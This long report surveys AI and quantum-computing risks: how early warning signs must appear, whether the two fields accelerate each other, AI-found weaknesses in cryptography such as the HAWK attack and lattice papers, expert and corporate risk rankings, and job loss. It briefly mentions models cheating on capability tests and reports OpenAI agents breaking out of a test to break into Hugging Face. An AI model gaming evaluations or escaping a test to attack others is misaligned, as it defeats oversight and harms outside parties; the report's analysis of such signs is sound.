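A warning sign is useful only if it appears early enough for people to respond. If a measure of AI's abilities doubles every d months and a response takes R months, people must begin responding by the time the measure reaches 1/2^(R/d) of the dangerous level. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins when AI can do tasks that take a person a working year, and that the length of the tasks it can do doubles every four months.

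| Response | Time it takes | Task length at which it must begin |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing work in a data centre | 1 month | about 1,700 hours |
| Setting up outside inspections | 12 months | 250 hours |
| Passing and applying a major law | 48 months | half an hour |

AI had passed the half-hour mark by early 2025, so a law of that kind would already be late. The 250-hour mark may still lie ahead, but METR can reliably measure only up to 16 hours. If progress were accelerating, as it would in an intelligence explosion, every mark would have to be lower. Slow preparations such as laws therefore have to start before there is any clear sign, while a pause can wait for one if officials already have the legal power and technical means to order it.

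By the same reasoning, governments should not wait for signs of Q-Day. Migration takes ten years or more, and the developers closest to a code-breaking machine may stop publishing their progress.

Warning signs for AI can be unreliable for two reasons. Companies currently measure the share of their own research that AI does, and they have an interest in the result. A model can also distort the measurement by cheating on tests, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring qubit errors. Outside evaluators with access to the companies' systems would help with both problems.

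People may also disagree about whether a sign has appeared. Christiano believes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one. He says it unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take full control. Others could reasonably see it as a badly secured test. If governments and companies had agreed beforehand to pause when agents break out of a test and attack another company, they could act without settling that disagreement first.

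## Whether AI and quantum computing speed each other up

There is much better evidence that AI speeds up quantum computing than that quantum computing speeds up AI, though futurist writing often claims both. If both were true, an intelligence explosion could bring Q-Day forward, and a quantum computer could set off an intelligence explosion. Quantum computers are unlikely to help much with training AI, at least with the algorithms known today. AI already gives engineers modest help in building quantum computers, and in 2026 it began to find weaknesses in encryption without using a quantum computer.

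### Would quantum computers speed up AI?

In *Quantum Supremacy* (2023), a book for general readers, the physicist Michio Kaku argued that AI and quantum computing complement each other, because AI can learn new tasks and quantum computers can supply the calculating power that learning takes. AI does need that power, since training a large model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, mostly to multiply huge tables of numbers. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained in a review that the book relies on the mistaken idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. Kaku's claim would hold only if someone found a quantum algorithm suited to training neural networks.

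The most promising candidate for speeding up AI is a quantum method for solving large sets of linear equations, which are common in machine learning. Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published it in 2009. In the best case, its running time grows with the logarithm of the number of equations, so going from a million equations to a trillion only doubles the running time.

Aaronson's *Read the fine print* (2015) sets out the conditions for the best case. The user must be able to load the data into the machine quickly. The table of coefficients must have a convenient structure, such as being mostly zeros, and small changes to it must not change the answer greatly. The user must also accept a summary of the answer, because a measurement reveals very little of it, and reading out a trillion numbers takes at least a trillion runs. Training a neural network fits the loading and reading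 conditions poorly, because developers have to load trillions of words and then want every one of the model's billions of settings.

Some proposals avoid the loading problem with a quantum memory that could look up many entries in superposition. Nobody has built one of useful size. Such a memory would also need working hardware for every entry, and an equal number of ordinary processors might do the job just as well.

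Many of the other speed-ups proposed for machine learning are quadratic, meaning that they cut the number of steps to roughly its square root, as Grover's algorithm does. But each error-corrected step is very slow. Suppose a quantum computer performs 100,000 such steps a second, which is a little faster than Google's design for attacking elliptic-curve keys, and an AI chip performs 100 trillion. The quantum computer catches up with a single chip only on a job that takes them both about three hours, and with a cluster of 100,000 chips only on a job that takes them both 32 years. The real times would be longer, because one multiplication needs many quantum steps. Babbush, McClean and others did this kind of calculation carefully in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2021), and concluded that early error-corrected machines are unlikely to gain anything from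 a quadratic speed-up.

Better ordinary algorithms have shrunk some of the larger quantum speedups. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that was exponentially faster than any known ordinary algorithm. Aaronson asked Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match it. In 2018 she found one that nearly did. The quantum algorithm needed its data stored in a special form, and Tang noticed that the same form lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, favoring the largest, which is enough to make good recommendations. She and others then used the same method to find ordinary algorithms that compete with quantum ones for clustering data and solving some kinds of linear equations. The quantum algorithms may still be faster, but no longer exponentially so.

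Another approach replaces the neural network with a quantum circuit that has adjustable settings. Training changes each setting in whichever direction improves the result, but in large, generic circuits the improvement from any change shrinks exponentially as qubits are added, until it is too small to measure. Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (2025) that the known ways of avoiding this tend to make the circuit so simple that an ordinary computer can imitate it. Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld (2024) compared 12 popular quantum models with standard non-quantum models on 160 small datasets, and the non-quantum models generally performed better. Removing entanglement, the specifically quantum link between qubits, often left the quantum models performing just as well or better.

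Some research suggests that quantum computers could speed up AI. Junyu Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that a quantum computer could in principle run the usual training method in time that grows only with the logarithm of the model's size, provided that most of the model's settings are zero and that training settles down steadily. They tested whether these conditions hold on models with up to 103 million settings, which are tiny by current standards. In 2025 Google researchers used a 68-qubit processor to learn to produce patterns of data that ordinary computers are believed unable to produce. The patterns came from quantum circuits, though, and nobody has shown such an advantage for text or pictures.

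Quantum computers could help AI indirectly by producing accurate data about molecules for chemistry models to learn from. This data would be valuable to chemists but do little for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues' arithmetic for feedback loops implies that an effect this close to zero makes the whole loop weak, however much AI helps quantum engineers.

### AI in quantum engineering

An error-corrected quantum computer repeatedly checks its qubits, and a program called a decoder works out from those checks which errors have occurred. Google's researchers trained a neural network decoder, AlphaQubit, first on simulated errors and then on data from a real chip. In the largest experiments on the Sycamore processor, AlphaQubit made 6% fewer errors than the most accurate conventional decoder, which is impractically slow, and 30% fewer than a fast one (Bausch and colleagues, 2024). A 30% cut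 is useful but not dramatic, since each enlargement of the error-correcting code on Google's Willow chip roughly halves the errors. The cut is therefore worth about half an enlargement, and perhaps more in larger codes.

The first AlphaQubit decoder was too slow to keep up with a superconducting chip, which produces a new round of error checks every microsecond. Its successor can keep up for logical qubits made of up to 241 physical qubits, according to *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior et al., 2025). Gidney's design for breaking RSA uses 1,352 physical qubits for each active logical qubit, so the decoder would need to keep pace with much larger logical qubits to support it.

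AI can also shorten the quantum calculation itself. In *Quantum circuit optimization with AlphaTensor* (2025), Ruiz and colleagues had an AI system play a game that rewarded using fewer of the operations that take up most of the resources in large quantum programs. For one type of multiplication used in cryptography, the system found circuits in which the number of these operations grows with roughly the 1.58th power of the number of bits, while the obvious method needs the square. For eight bits, that is about 27 operations instead of 64. Mathematicians already knew an equivalent method for ordinary computers, which the system rediscovered for quantum circuits.

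Gidney's redesign, which cut the number of qubits needed to break RSA twentyfold, had a far larger effect than any of this. An AI system that could produce ideas of that quality would bring Q-Day forward far more than a better decoder would. Such a system now looks less remote because AI has begun to do original work in the mathematics of codebreaking.

### HAWK, July 2026

HAWK was a post-quantum signature method that NIST was considering adding to its first set. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had improved the best known attack on HAWK in 60 hours of work, halving the strength of its keys. Cryptographers measure strength as an exponent, so halving 128 bits of strength, for example, reduces the attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of 18 billion billion.

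The model found a symmetry in the mathematical grid that HAWK relies on. Doubling the size of the keys would restore their strength but remove much of HAWK's appeal, according to CyberScoop. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the work used about $100,000 worth of model time and that the people involved mostly managed the project and checked calculations. These details come from Anthropic, but HAWK's designers withdrew their method because of the attack, according to the security company Keyfactor. A second result affected only a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

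People had broken candidate methods before, including one in about an hour on a laptop, and such reviews exist to find these flaws. This case is new because finding a flaw that specialists had missed took only $100,000 and very little human expertise.

Human researchers in this field can also be wrong. On 31 July Daniel Simon, whose early work helped inspire Shor's algorithm, circulated a draft of a quantum method that would have threatened lattice cryptography, which includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA. About two weeks later, three other researchers proved that his argument could not work, according to Keyfactor.

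### The lattice papers of 30 November

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave independent cryptographers and the US government drafts of four papers on lattice cryptography that it had produced with unreleased Claude models. Rumours spread before the papers were published. On 27 November Aaronson wrote of a coming "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" that would not endanger systems in use (The Tech Portal, 2026, *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption*). The next day the *Guardian* reported that AI companies held findings that might upend the security of the internet (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). On 29 November a panel of 21 cryptographers launched a website called Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which made people more nervous.

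Anthropic published the papers on the evening of 30 November. One described a quantum algorithm that is "asymptotically" faster than earlier ones for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company said the method is far slower than existing attacks at real key sizes, and that its attempts to turn the method into a practical threat had failed. It still called the two standards among the strongest available, but said its long-term confidence in them had fallen.

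The review group published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. It agreed that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards, and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. On 1 December, Cloudflare researchers called the work "purely theoretical", according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*.

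### What "asymptotically faster" means

One method is asymptotically faster than another if it is faster on all large enough problems, though it may be slower at every size people use. Suppose method A takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n, and method B takes 10^30 × n² steps. B is asymptotically much faster, because doubling n only quadruples its steps. But A is faster for every size up to 113, and at size 50 it is more than a billion billion times faster.

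A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Someone who knows a lattice's secret can easily find the grid point closest to a given spot, but for anyone else the search is infeasible once there are several hundred dimensions. ML-KEM builds its lattice from blocks of numbers that follow a repeating pattern, which keeps keys short and fast to use. Every version uses blocks of n = 256 numbers. The smallest version arranges its blocks two by two, so its rank, k, is 2, and the larger versions have k = 3 and k = 4.

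CIRG gives the new attack's running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

n^(c × log n), where c grows with k

If k is fixed and n grows, the work increases far more slowly than exponentially. With c = 1, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the work from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas work of 2^n would go from 2^256 to 2^512. But the stronger versions of ML-KEM use a larger k, and the attack takes much more work as k rises.

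At the smallest sizes in use, CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. NIST requires the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as guessing a 128-bit key, which takes up to 2^128 tries. (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gave 2^1000 as the number of qubits, but CIRG was counting operations.) Putting n = 256 into the formula gives 2^(64c), so the estimate implies that c is now above 15. By this rough calculation, someone would have to reduce c to about 2 to rival the existing attacks. Aaronson, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), also said that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation needed for a higher rank.

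CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed at practical sizes. Justin Drake, a researcher at Ethereum, said that "history points to large constants melting", according to The Block. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of CIRG, thinks the gap remains very large, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Lyubashevsky's caution seems better founded for now, because a drop from 2^1000 to 2^128 is larger than constant-factor improvements usually deliver.

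The result still matters because it exploits the repeating pattern in the blocks. The designers of ML-KEM, then called Kyber, had observed that the best known attacks did not use this pattern, in a passage that The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted in June. The best attacks still don't use it, but a general method now does. Anthropic's other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which lack the pattern and are slower to use.

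CIRG separately mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers, which build on OpenAI's refutation of a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain puzzles are. AI companies are thus contributing to the mathematics behind attacks on cryptography in more than one way.

### The warnings of 2 December concerned something else

On 2 December the US National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Its release, quoted in Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), called this a significant threat alongside existing concerns about quantum computing. The same day the NSA, the White House's cyber office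 and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar call to accelerate the move. Eight technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, endorsed the American call.

The warning came two days after the lattice papers and looked like a reaction to them, but it told people to adopt the standards those papers had examined. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the NSA had referred to "companies", in the plural, and had left its lattice-based standards unchanged. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the investor Nic Carter suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster way to attack RSA or elliptic curves with ordinary computers, or that the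 NSA might be worried about lattices after all.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that settled part of the question. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name the affected methods.

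| | Published lattice result | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | 30 November | 2 December, with more detail on 5 December |
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Affects | The mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, at impractical sizes | Some encryption now in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Needs a quantum computer | Yes, an impossibly large one | Not stated |
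| Outsiders can check it | Yes | No |

The most likely targets are the older public-key methods, since the companies say the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. In its guidance, the NSA also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. A longer key is a poor defence against Shor's algorithm, so the advice would make more sense against an attack that runs on ordinary computers. It is weak evidence of such an attack, though, because the agency's older rules already required keys of that length.

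Outsiders cannot verify how serious the findings are. The two companies benefit from a reputation for powerful models, but they are also spending money because of what they know. They have moved the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, earlier than Google's 2029 deadline. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said that companies had been briefed on information that was not yet public, and told people not to underestimate it.

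### Bitcoin, reassurance and complaints

The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI* reports that Bitcoin's price fell by nearly 14% on 3 December and attributes the fall to anxiety over the technology companies' warning. The total value of cryptocurrencies dropped below $2 trillion. The timing fits that explanation, but other factors may also have contributed.

Some of the reassurance investors had heard concerned the lattice result, not the undisclosed findings. On 30 November the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, correctly said that the lattice result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum, which use elliptic-curve rather than lattice-based signatures. His statement offers no reassurance if the undisclosed findings concern elliptic curves. Yi He, co-chief executive of the exchange Binance, said after the NSA's warning that recent advances posed no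 immediate threat to either currency. The British government and Germany's cyber agency also saw no immediate threat on 3 December. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported the same day that, according to experts, there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The later joint statement is compatible with that, since a method can have a weakness that nobody can yet exploit.

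Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to calm cryptocurrency owners. Other experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms. The complaint is fair for the three days before 30 November, when Anthropic could easily have said in one sentence that no deployed system was at risk. It is less fair for the undisclosed findings, because naming the affected methods would show attackers where to look, while saying nothing would give organisations no reason to hurry.

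Some cryptographers defended the research. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a CIRG member, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because surviving attacks is the only reason to trust it. Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of computing's Turing Award, wrote in *Fortune* on 4 December that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But the research could still help adversaries if they stole its findings or the models. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access and tightened security.

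### The case for swappable algorithms

Engineers call a system "crypto-agile" if they can replace its encryption without rebuilding it. In such a system, programs get the current signature method from a shared library, and an administrator can change it in one place. Otherwise, each application has its own copy of a particular algorithm, and somebody has to find and rewrite every copy. Otto (2026) concluded on 2 December, in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, that the episode had made agility the real measure of readiness, rather than faith in any one algorithm.

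HAWK and the lattice papers strongly support that view. If a few days of computing can halve the strength of a method that experts had studied for two years, equipment built to last twenty years should not depend on one algorithm. CIRG also wants NIST to standardise more methods that rest on different mathematics, even if they are slower. NIST has already chosen one, HQC, as a backup to ML-KEM.

Agility adds risk, because every extra method is more code that can contain mistakes, and a system that accepts several methods lets an attacker try to steer both sides towards the weakest. In the Logjam attack of 2015, researchers tricked web connections into using deliberately weak keys left over from American export rules of the 1990s. An agile system therefore has to be as good at removing old methods as at adding new ones. Swapping methods also doesn't protect messages that a spy has already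 copied. Hybrids protect those messages better, but many current hybrids pair ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, which gives less protection if AI has found a flaw in elliptic curves. Pairing a lattice method with one like HQC would be safer, though slower.

These events also complicate Mosca's rule, in which z is the number of years until Q-Day. AI could weaken the old encryption before anyone builds a large quantum computer, so z should be the time until the first usable attack of any kind. The expert surveys do not estimate that time, and a mathematical attack might need no new machine, in which case nobody could anticipate it by watching error rates fall. AI could also weaken the replacement encryption, so an organisation that plans for one migration may need a second, possibly with much less notice.

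## Which social risks the literature discusses most

The most discussed AI risk differs by source. Large companies most often mention discrimination by AI systems. Specialists in AI risk most often name weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern, followed by the concentration of power. News articles discuss harm to society far more than human extinction. Writing on quantum technology focuses more clearly on one risk, the breaking of encryption, though quantum experts who rated eight possible futures thought unequal access was more likely.

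### How 272 experts ranked AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) give the fullest ranking in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. In autumn 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds.

The 24 risks they rated come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its researchers collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks (documents that classify the dangers of AI) and sorted them into 24 categories. These include biased decisions, loss of privacy, and AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

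For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something without a price, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Assuming governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average chance was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or spread copies of itself, and 21.0% for the deliberate use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks.

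Those figures are high partly because the definition is broad. If two million workers each lost $50,000 in pay, the total loss would be $100 billion, so an expert could foresee a "catastrophe" in which nobody died. The study also warns against combining the risks as if they were unrelated. Eighteen unrelated risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but these risks overlap and would tend to occur together.

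The experts' estimates may also be too high. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do, and those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%, but those figures are for a far worse event, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case.

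The order of the risks should be more reliable than the percentages, but the five highest average severities, between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, are too close to rank. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so a different group of 34 to 163 people judged each one, and specialists in weapons may be more pessimistic than specialists in privacy.

A second question avoids that problem because every expert saw all 24 risks and chose the three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of the experts chose that risk. People's overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth for severity.

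The experts largely agreed that AI users and the wider public were the most vulnerable, and that most of the responsibility for acting lay with developers of general-purpose AI and with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated firms that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable.

The ranking changes if governments and companies take sensible, affordable precautions. The chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics, meaning a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems, falls from 17% to 7%. Five risks stay above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, the concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment. Inequality and unemployment is not among the five most severe risks without precautions, but it becomes more prominent with them, probably because a safer AI model can still replace a worker.

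### What companies and newspapers mention

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) then checked which of the same 24 risks big companies acknowledge in public. They gathered 539 documents for the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, including an annual report from every company. A language model marked the passages that acknowledged a risk, and people checked its decisions. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000.

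| Rank | Experts: average severity out of 5 | Experts: share choosing it as a top-three concern | 100 largest companies: share acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) | Discrimination (41%) |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics (3.49) | Concentration of power (23.5%) | Weapons and cyberattacks (35%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) | Fraud and scams (29%) |
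| 4 | Concentration of power (3.47) | Loss of a shared reality (21.6%) | Loss of privacy (26%) |
| 5 | False information (3.44) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) | Devaluation of human creativity (25%) |

Weapons and cyberattacks is the only risk in all three columns, partly because the category is broad. A bank that warns investors about AI-written malware and a company that fears an engineered virus count as acknowledging the same risk.

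Otherwise the companies' list has little in common with the experts'. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the concentration of power or competitive dynamics, and only four acknowledged dangerous capabilities. The rank correlation between the experts' severity ratings and the companies' mentions was −0.16, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. With only 23 risks, the true figure could plausibly lie between −0.54 and 0.28. Of the 13 large companies that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged that AI might pursue goals of its own.

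Companies seem to report the risks that could cost them money, and have much less reason to warn the public that they might become too powerful. A company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each extra point of vulnerability, on a five-point scale, that experts assigned to its sector. The sample covers only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which do write about catastrophic risks.

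Newspapers have different priorities again. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts AI news from six regions by type of risk. In one region, 50.9% of the articles covered societal risks, 32.9% covered legal risks and risks to people's rights, and 6.7% covered existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future. "Societal" is a broad label, so the figure doesn't show whether journalists write more about jobs or about misinformation.

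News coverage of AI risks also varies by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that socioeconomic and environmental risks, which include inequality, appeared in 44.6% of AI articles in South Africa, 37.3% in the United States and 28.9% in India.

### Two kinds of writing on AI

A common view is that people who expect an intelligence explosion write about weapons, control and power, while general AI policy concentrates on jobs, inequality and misinformation. The first claim holds up well. Two of the three classes of risk in the paper by Chan and colleagues were loss of control and the erosion of checks on power, and the labour market was one item in the third.

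Writing on catastrophic AI risk more generally has a similar balance. The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) has about 12 pages on biological, cyber and autonomous weapons and 14 on AI that pursues unintended goals, including four on self-improvement. Another dozen or so pages cover mass unemployment and four other slow-moving harms: the erosion of truth, the concentration of power, the lock-in of today's values, and growing dependence on machines. The chapter still treats mass unemployment as a possible catastrophe, because it could destabilise whole economies.

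Futurists do write about jobs when asked about daily life. *Work Quake*, a chapter published by Imagining the Digital Future, collects 17 essays on work and meaning. It is one of 11 chapters drawn from hundreds of experts' answers to a question about human resilience. James Hutson, a university researcher, expects a sharp social and economic dislocation by about 2030 and thinks widespread unemployment is likely unless governments intervene. Stephen Downes, of Canada's National Research Council, expects AI and robots to eliminate most white-collar and blue-collar work, but thinks people will adapt easily. The essays are opinions written in response to a question the editors chose, so they show that the subject interests futurists but not how it ranks against other risks.

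The counts give less support to the second half. Misinformation does rank high in the Delphi study, where three of the 24 categories cover it and all three are in the top five for severity or concern. Inequality and unemployment is in neither top five, and only 3% of the largest companies acknowledge it. The experts' top two concerns were weapons and concentrated power, which are supposed to preoccupy the other camp.

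This could mean that fears about very powerful AI have spread into ordinary policy work, or it could reflect who took part. The panellists were AI risk specialists, about two thirds of them at universities or other research organisations. A panel of labour economists or trade unionists would probably have ranked jobs higher.

### Does encryption dominate writing on quantum technology?

*Can Quantum Physics Help Fight Climate Change?* (2025), an analysis of press releases, found a common fear that quantum computers would break modern encryption. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (2026) reports conversations with people outside the field, who mostly raised cybersecurity when discussing technological risks. When they considered the wider public good, they also raised inequality, and usually worried that only a few powerful organisations would profit.

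Academic writers on ethics discuss a wider range of risks. After the threat to encryption, Meckel and colleagues name the concentration of wealth among the few organisations that can afford to build quantum computers, a "quantum divide" between those with the technology and those without, and dual use, where a civilian technology also has military uses. *A Holistic Approach to Quantum Ethics Education* (2023) adds exaggerated claims, environmental harm and the lack of diversity among people working in the field.

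Oxford researchers and the consultancy EY compared several of these risks. For *Towards responsible quantum computing* (2023), Ten Holter, Inglesant and colleagues asked 38 quantum experts to rate the impact and probability of eight possible futures as low, medium or high.

| Possible future | Experts who rated its impact high | Experts who rated its probability high |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few countries or regions have access | 18 | 21 |
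| A few companies monopolise the market | 21 | 10 |
| Code-breaking outpaces the defences against it | 27 | 10 |
| Quantum methods make transmitted data completely secure | 14 | 10 |
| Quantum computers save energy and help limit climate change | 26 | 9 |
| Companies and researchers collaborate openly | 21 | 8 |
| Quantum computers use far more energy and materials | 16 | 5 |
| Governments cooperate across borders | 20 | 5 |

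Code-breaking had the most votes for high impact, but 15 of the 38 experts thought it unlikely. The question asked whether quantum computers would outpace the defences, so someone who expected Q-Day but trusted post-quantum encryption to arrive first could answer "low". The answers also predate the American encryption standards of 2024 and newer estimates that a much smaller quantum computer than previously thought could break widely used encryption. The divide between countries may have seemed likely because a handful of them already provided most of the world's public funding. With 38 respondents, most of them British, the table is a rough guide at best.

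The literature regularly discusses dual use, but covers some quantum technologies more than others. *Current and Future Directions for Responsible Quantum Technologies* (2025), an agenda from researchers in the field, calls for particular attention to the dual uses of quantum computing, communications and sensing. According to *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025), the ethical debate concentrates on computing and communications and neglects sensing, even though sensors are closer to practical use. For example, a sensor that measures gravity or magnetic fields very precisely might guide a submarine without satellites.

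Writers rarely discuss job losses as a risk. None of the eight futures concerns jobs, and writers who mention employment usually promise new jobs. According to one of the press releases, a Colorado bill would create 10,000 jobs through tax credits for the quantum industry. Writers have good reason to say little about job losses, since quantum computers would not do most office work.

| Risk | Writing on an intelligence explosion | General writing on AI | Writing on quantum technology |
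|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Central | Experts' top concern; 35% of large companies | Broken encryption is central; dual use appears on most ethics lists |
| Loss of control over AI | Central | 2% of large companies acknowledge AI with goals of its own | Not an issue |
| Concentration of power | Central | Experts' second concern; no large company | Fear of monopoly |
| Inequality | A side issue | Prominent in the news, less so among companies | The quantum divide, rated the most probable of eight futures |
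| Jobs | One item among many | 3% of large companies | Mainly a promised benefit |
| False information | A side issue | High among experts' concerns | Hype about the technology itself |

The emphasis on encryption can make unequal access worse. *Democratization of Quantum Technologies* (2022) argues that fear of code-breaking gives governments a reason to restrict even quantum computers too small to break any key in real use, for instance through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates countries' export controls. Governments could reply that they have to act before a dangerous machine exists, but the restrictions would still make it harder for poorer countries to get the technology.

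### Why frequency of mention does not measure danger

Some risks come up often because they are easy to observe. Researchers can send an AI recruitment tool two identical job applications under different names and measure the bias that same day. Nobody can run a similar test for the seizure of a government, so documents based on evidence will discuss bias much more than coups, whichever is more dangerous. News coverage has the same slant because reporters need an event to report.

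The ranking also depends on how researchers draw their categories. Disinformation and the loss of a shared reality are closely related, and 22.1% and 21.6% of the Delphi experts, respectively, chose them as top concerns. Combined, they would overtake weapons and cyberattacks unless more than three quarters of the experts who chose one had also chosen the other. The Repository also divides economic harm among related categories. A writer's loss of work to AI could go under unemployment or the devaluation of human effort, and the definition of concentrated power also mentions inequality. Each risk in the database goes into a single category, so dividing a subject makes it look smaller.

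New frameworks also usually build on existing ones, so twenty mentions of a risk may go back to one original argument. The counts are related too, since the Delphi study and the company study share a list of risks and most of their lead authors, and Grey and Segerie draw on the same Repository. Agreement among these sources on which risks exist is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

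Rare mention is also a poor measure of a risk's severity. A risk that few people discuss may be a neglected danger, or people may have examined it and found the argument weak. Counting mentions is not enough to tell these cases apart, so expert estimates of severity are useful despite their faults.

### What the rankings leave out

None of the Repository's 24 categories is an intelligence explosion. The closest is dangerous capabilities, which includes AI that can develop AI. A sudden acceleration would make many of the other risks worse at once, and rating each risk separately cannot show that. The five-year horizon also excludes anything after September 2030, and many forecasts put general AI later than that.

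In the Delphi study, the researchers did not ask which risks people can reduce. A government with a limited budget might do more good by tackling a moderate risk with a cheap remedy, such as fraud, than by tackling a severe one that nobody knows how to reduce. The researchers also left the welfare of AI systems out of their main results, because the scale measured harm to people and the experts could not agree on what the question meant.

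Of the 211 experts who gave a region, 167 came from North America or Europe and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. Only two came from Africa, even though South African news coverage gave the most attention to socioeconomic harm in the comparison above.

The lists for AI and for quantum technology also treat the two fields separately. In 2023 the quantum experts considered only quantum computers that outpace the defences. Their options did not include AI that finds weaknesses in encryption without a quantum computer, which Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026.

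## Work and wages

Specialists in AI risk rank job losses below weapons and concentrated power, but an intelligence explosion would probably affect most households through their pay. People use "job loss" to mean four different things, and any of them can happen without the others.

### Four meanings of job loss

Suppose an insurance firm has ten clerks who process claims. If AI takes over half of each clerk's tasks, the firm has automated *tasks*. All ten clerks may keep their jobs and spend the time saved on difficult claims. If the firm decides that five clerks are enough, it cuts *jobs*. It might instead keep all ten but lower their *wages*, because AI now does the part of the work that took years to learn and almost anyone could do the rest. Human labour is *no longer needed* if AI can also do every other kind of work the clerks might move to, so cheaply that nobody will pay them enough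 to live on.

Researchers measure an occupation's "exposure" to AI by estimating how many of its tasks a language model could do or speed up, and newspapers often misreport the result as a number of jobs at risk. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) lists firms that have linked AI to smaller workforces. Amazon's chief executive, for example, said in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's corporate staff in the coming years. Rohde accepts that such cases do not prove AI is replacing workers one for one. A company that hired too many people may also find it more flattering to attribute the cuts to AI.

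No country has yet reached the point where it no longer needs human labour. The case that one could comes from economic theory.

### How automation displaces workers and draws them back

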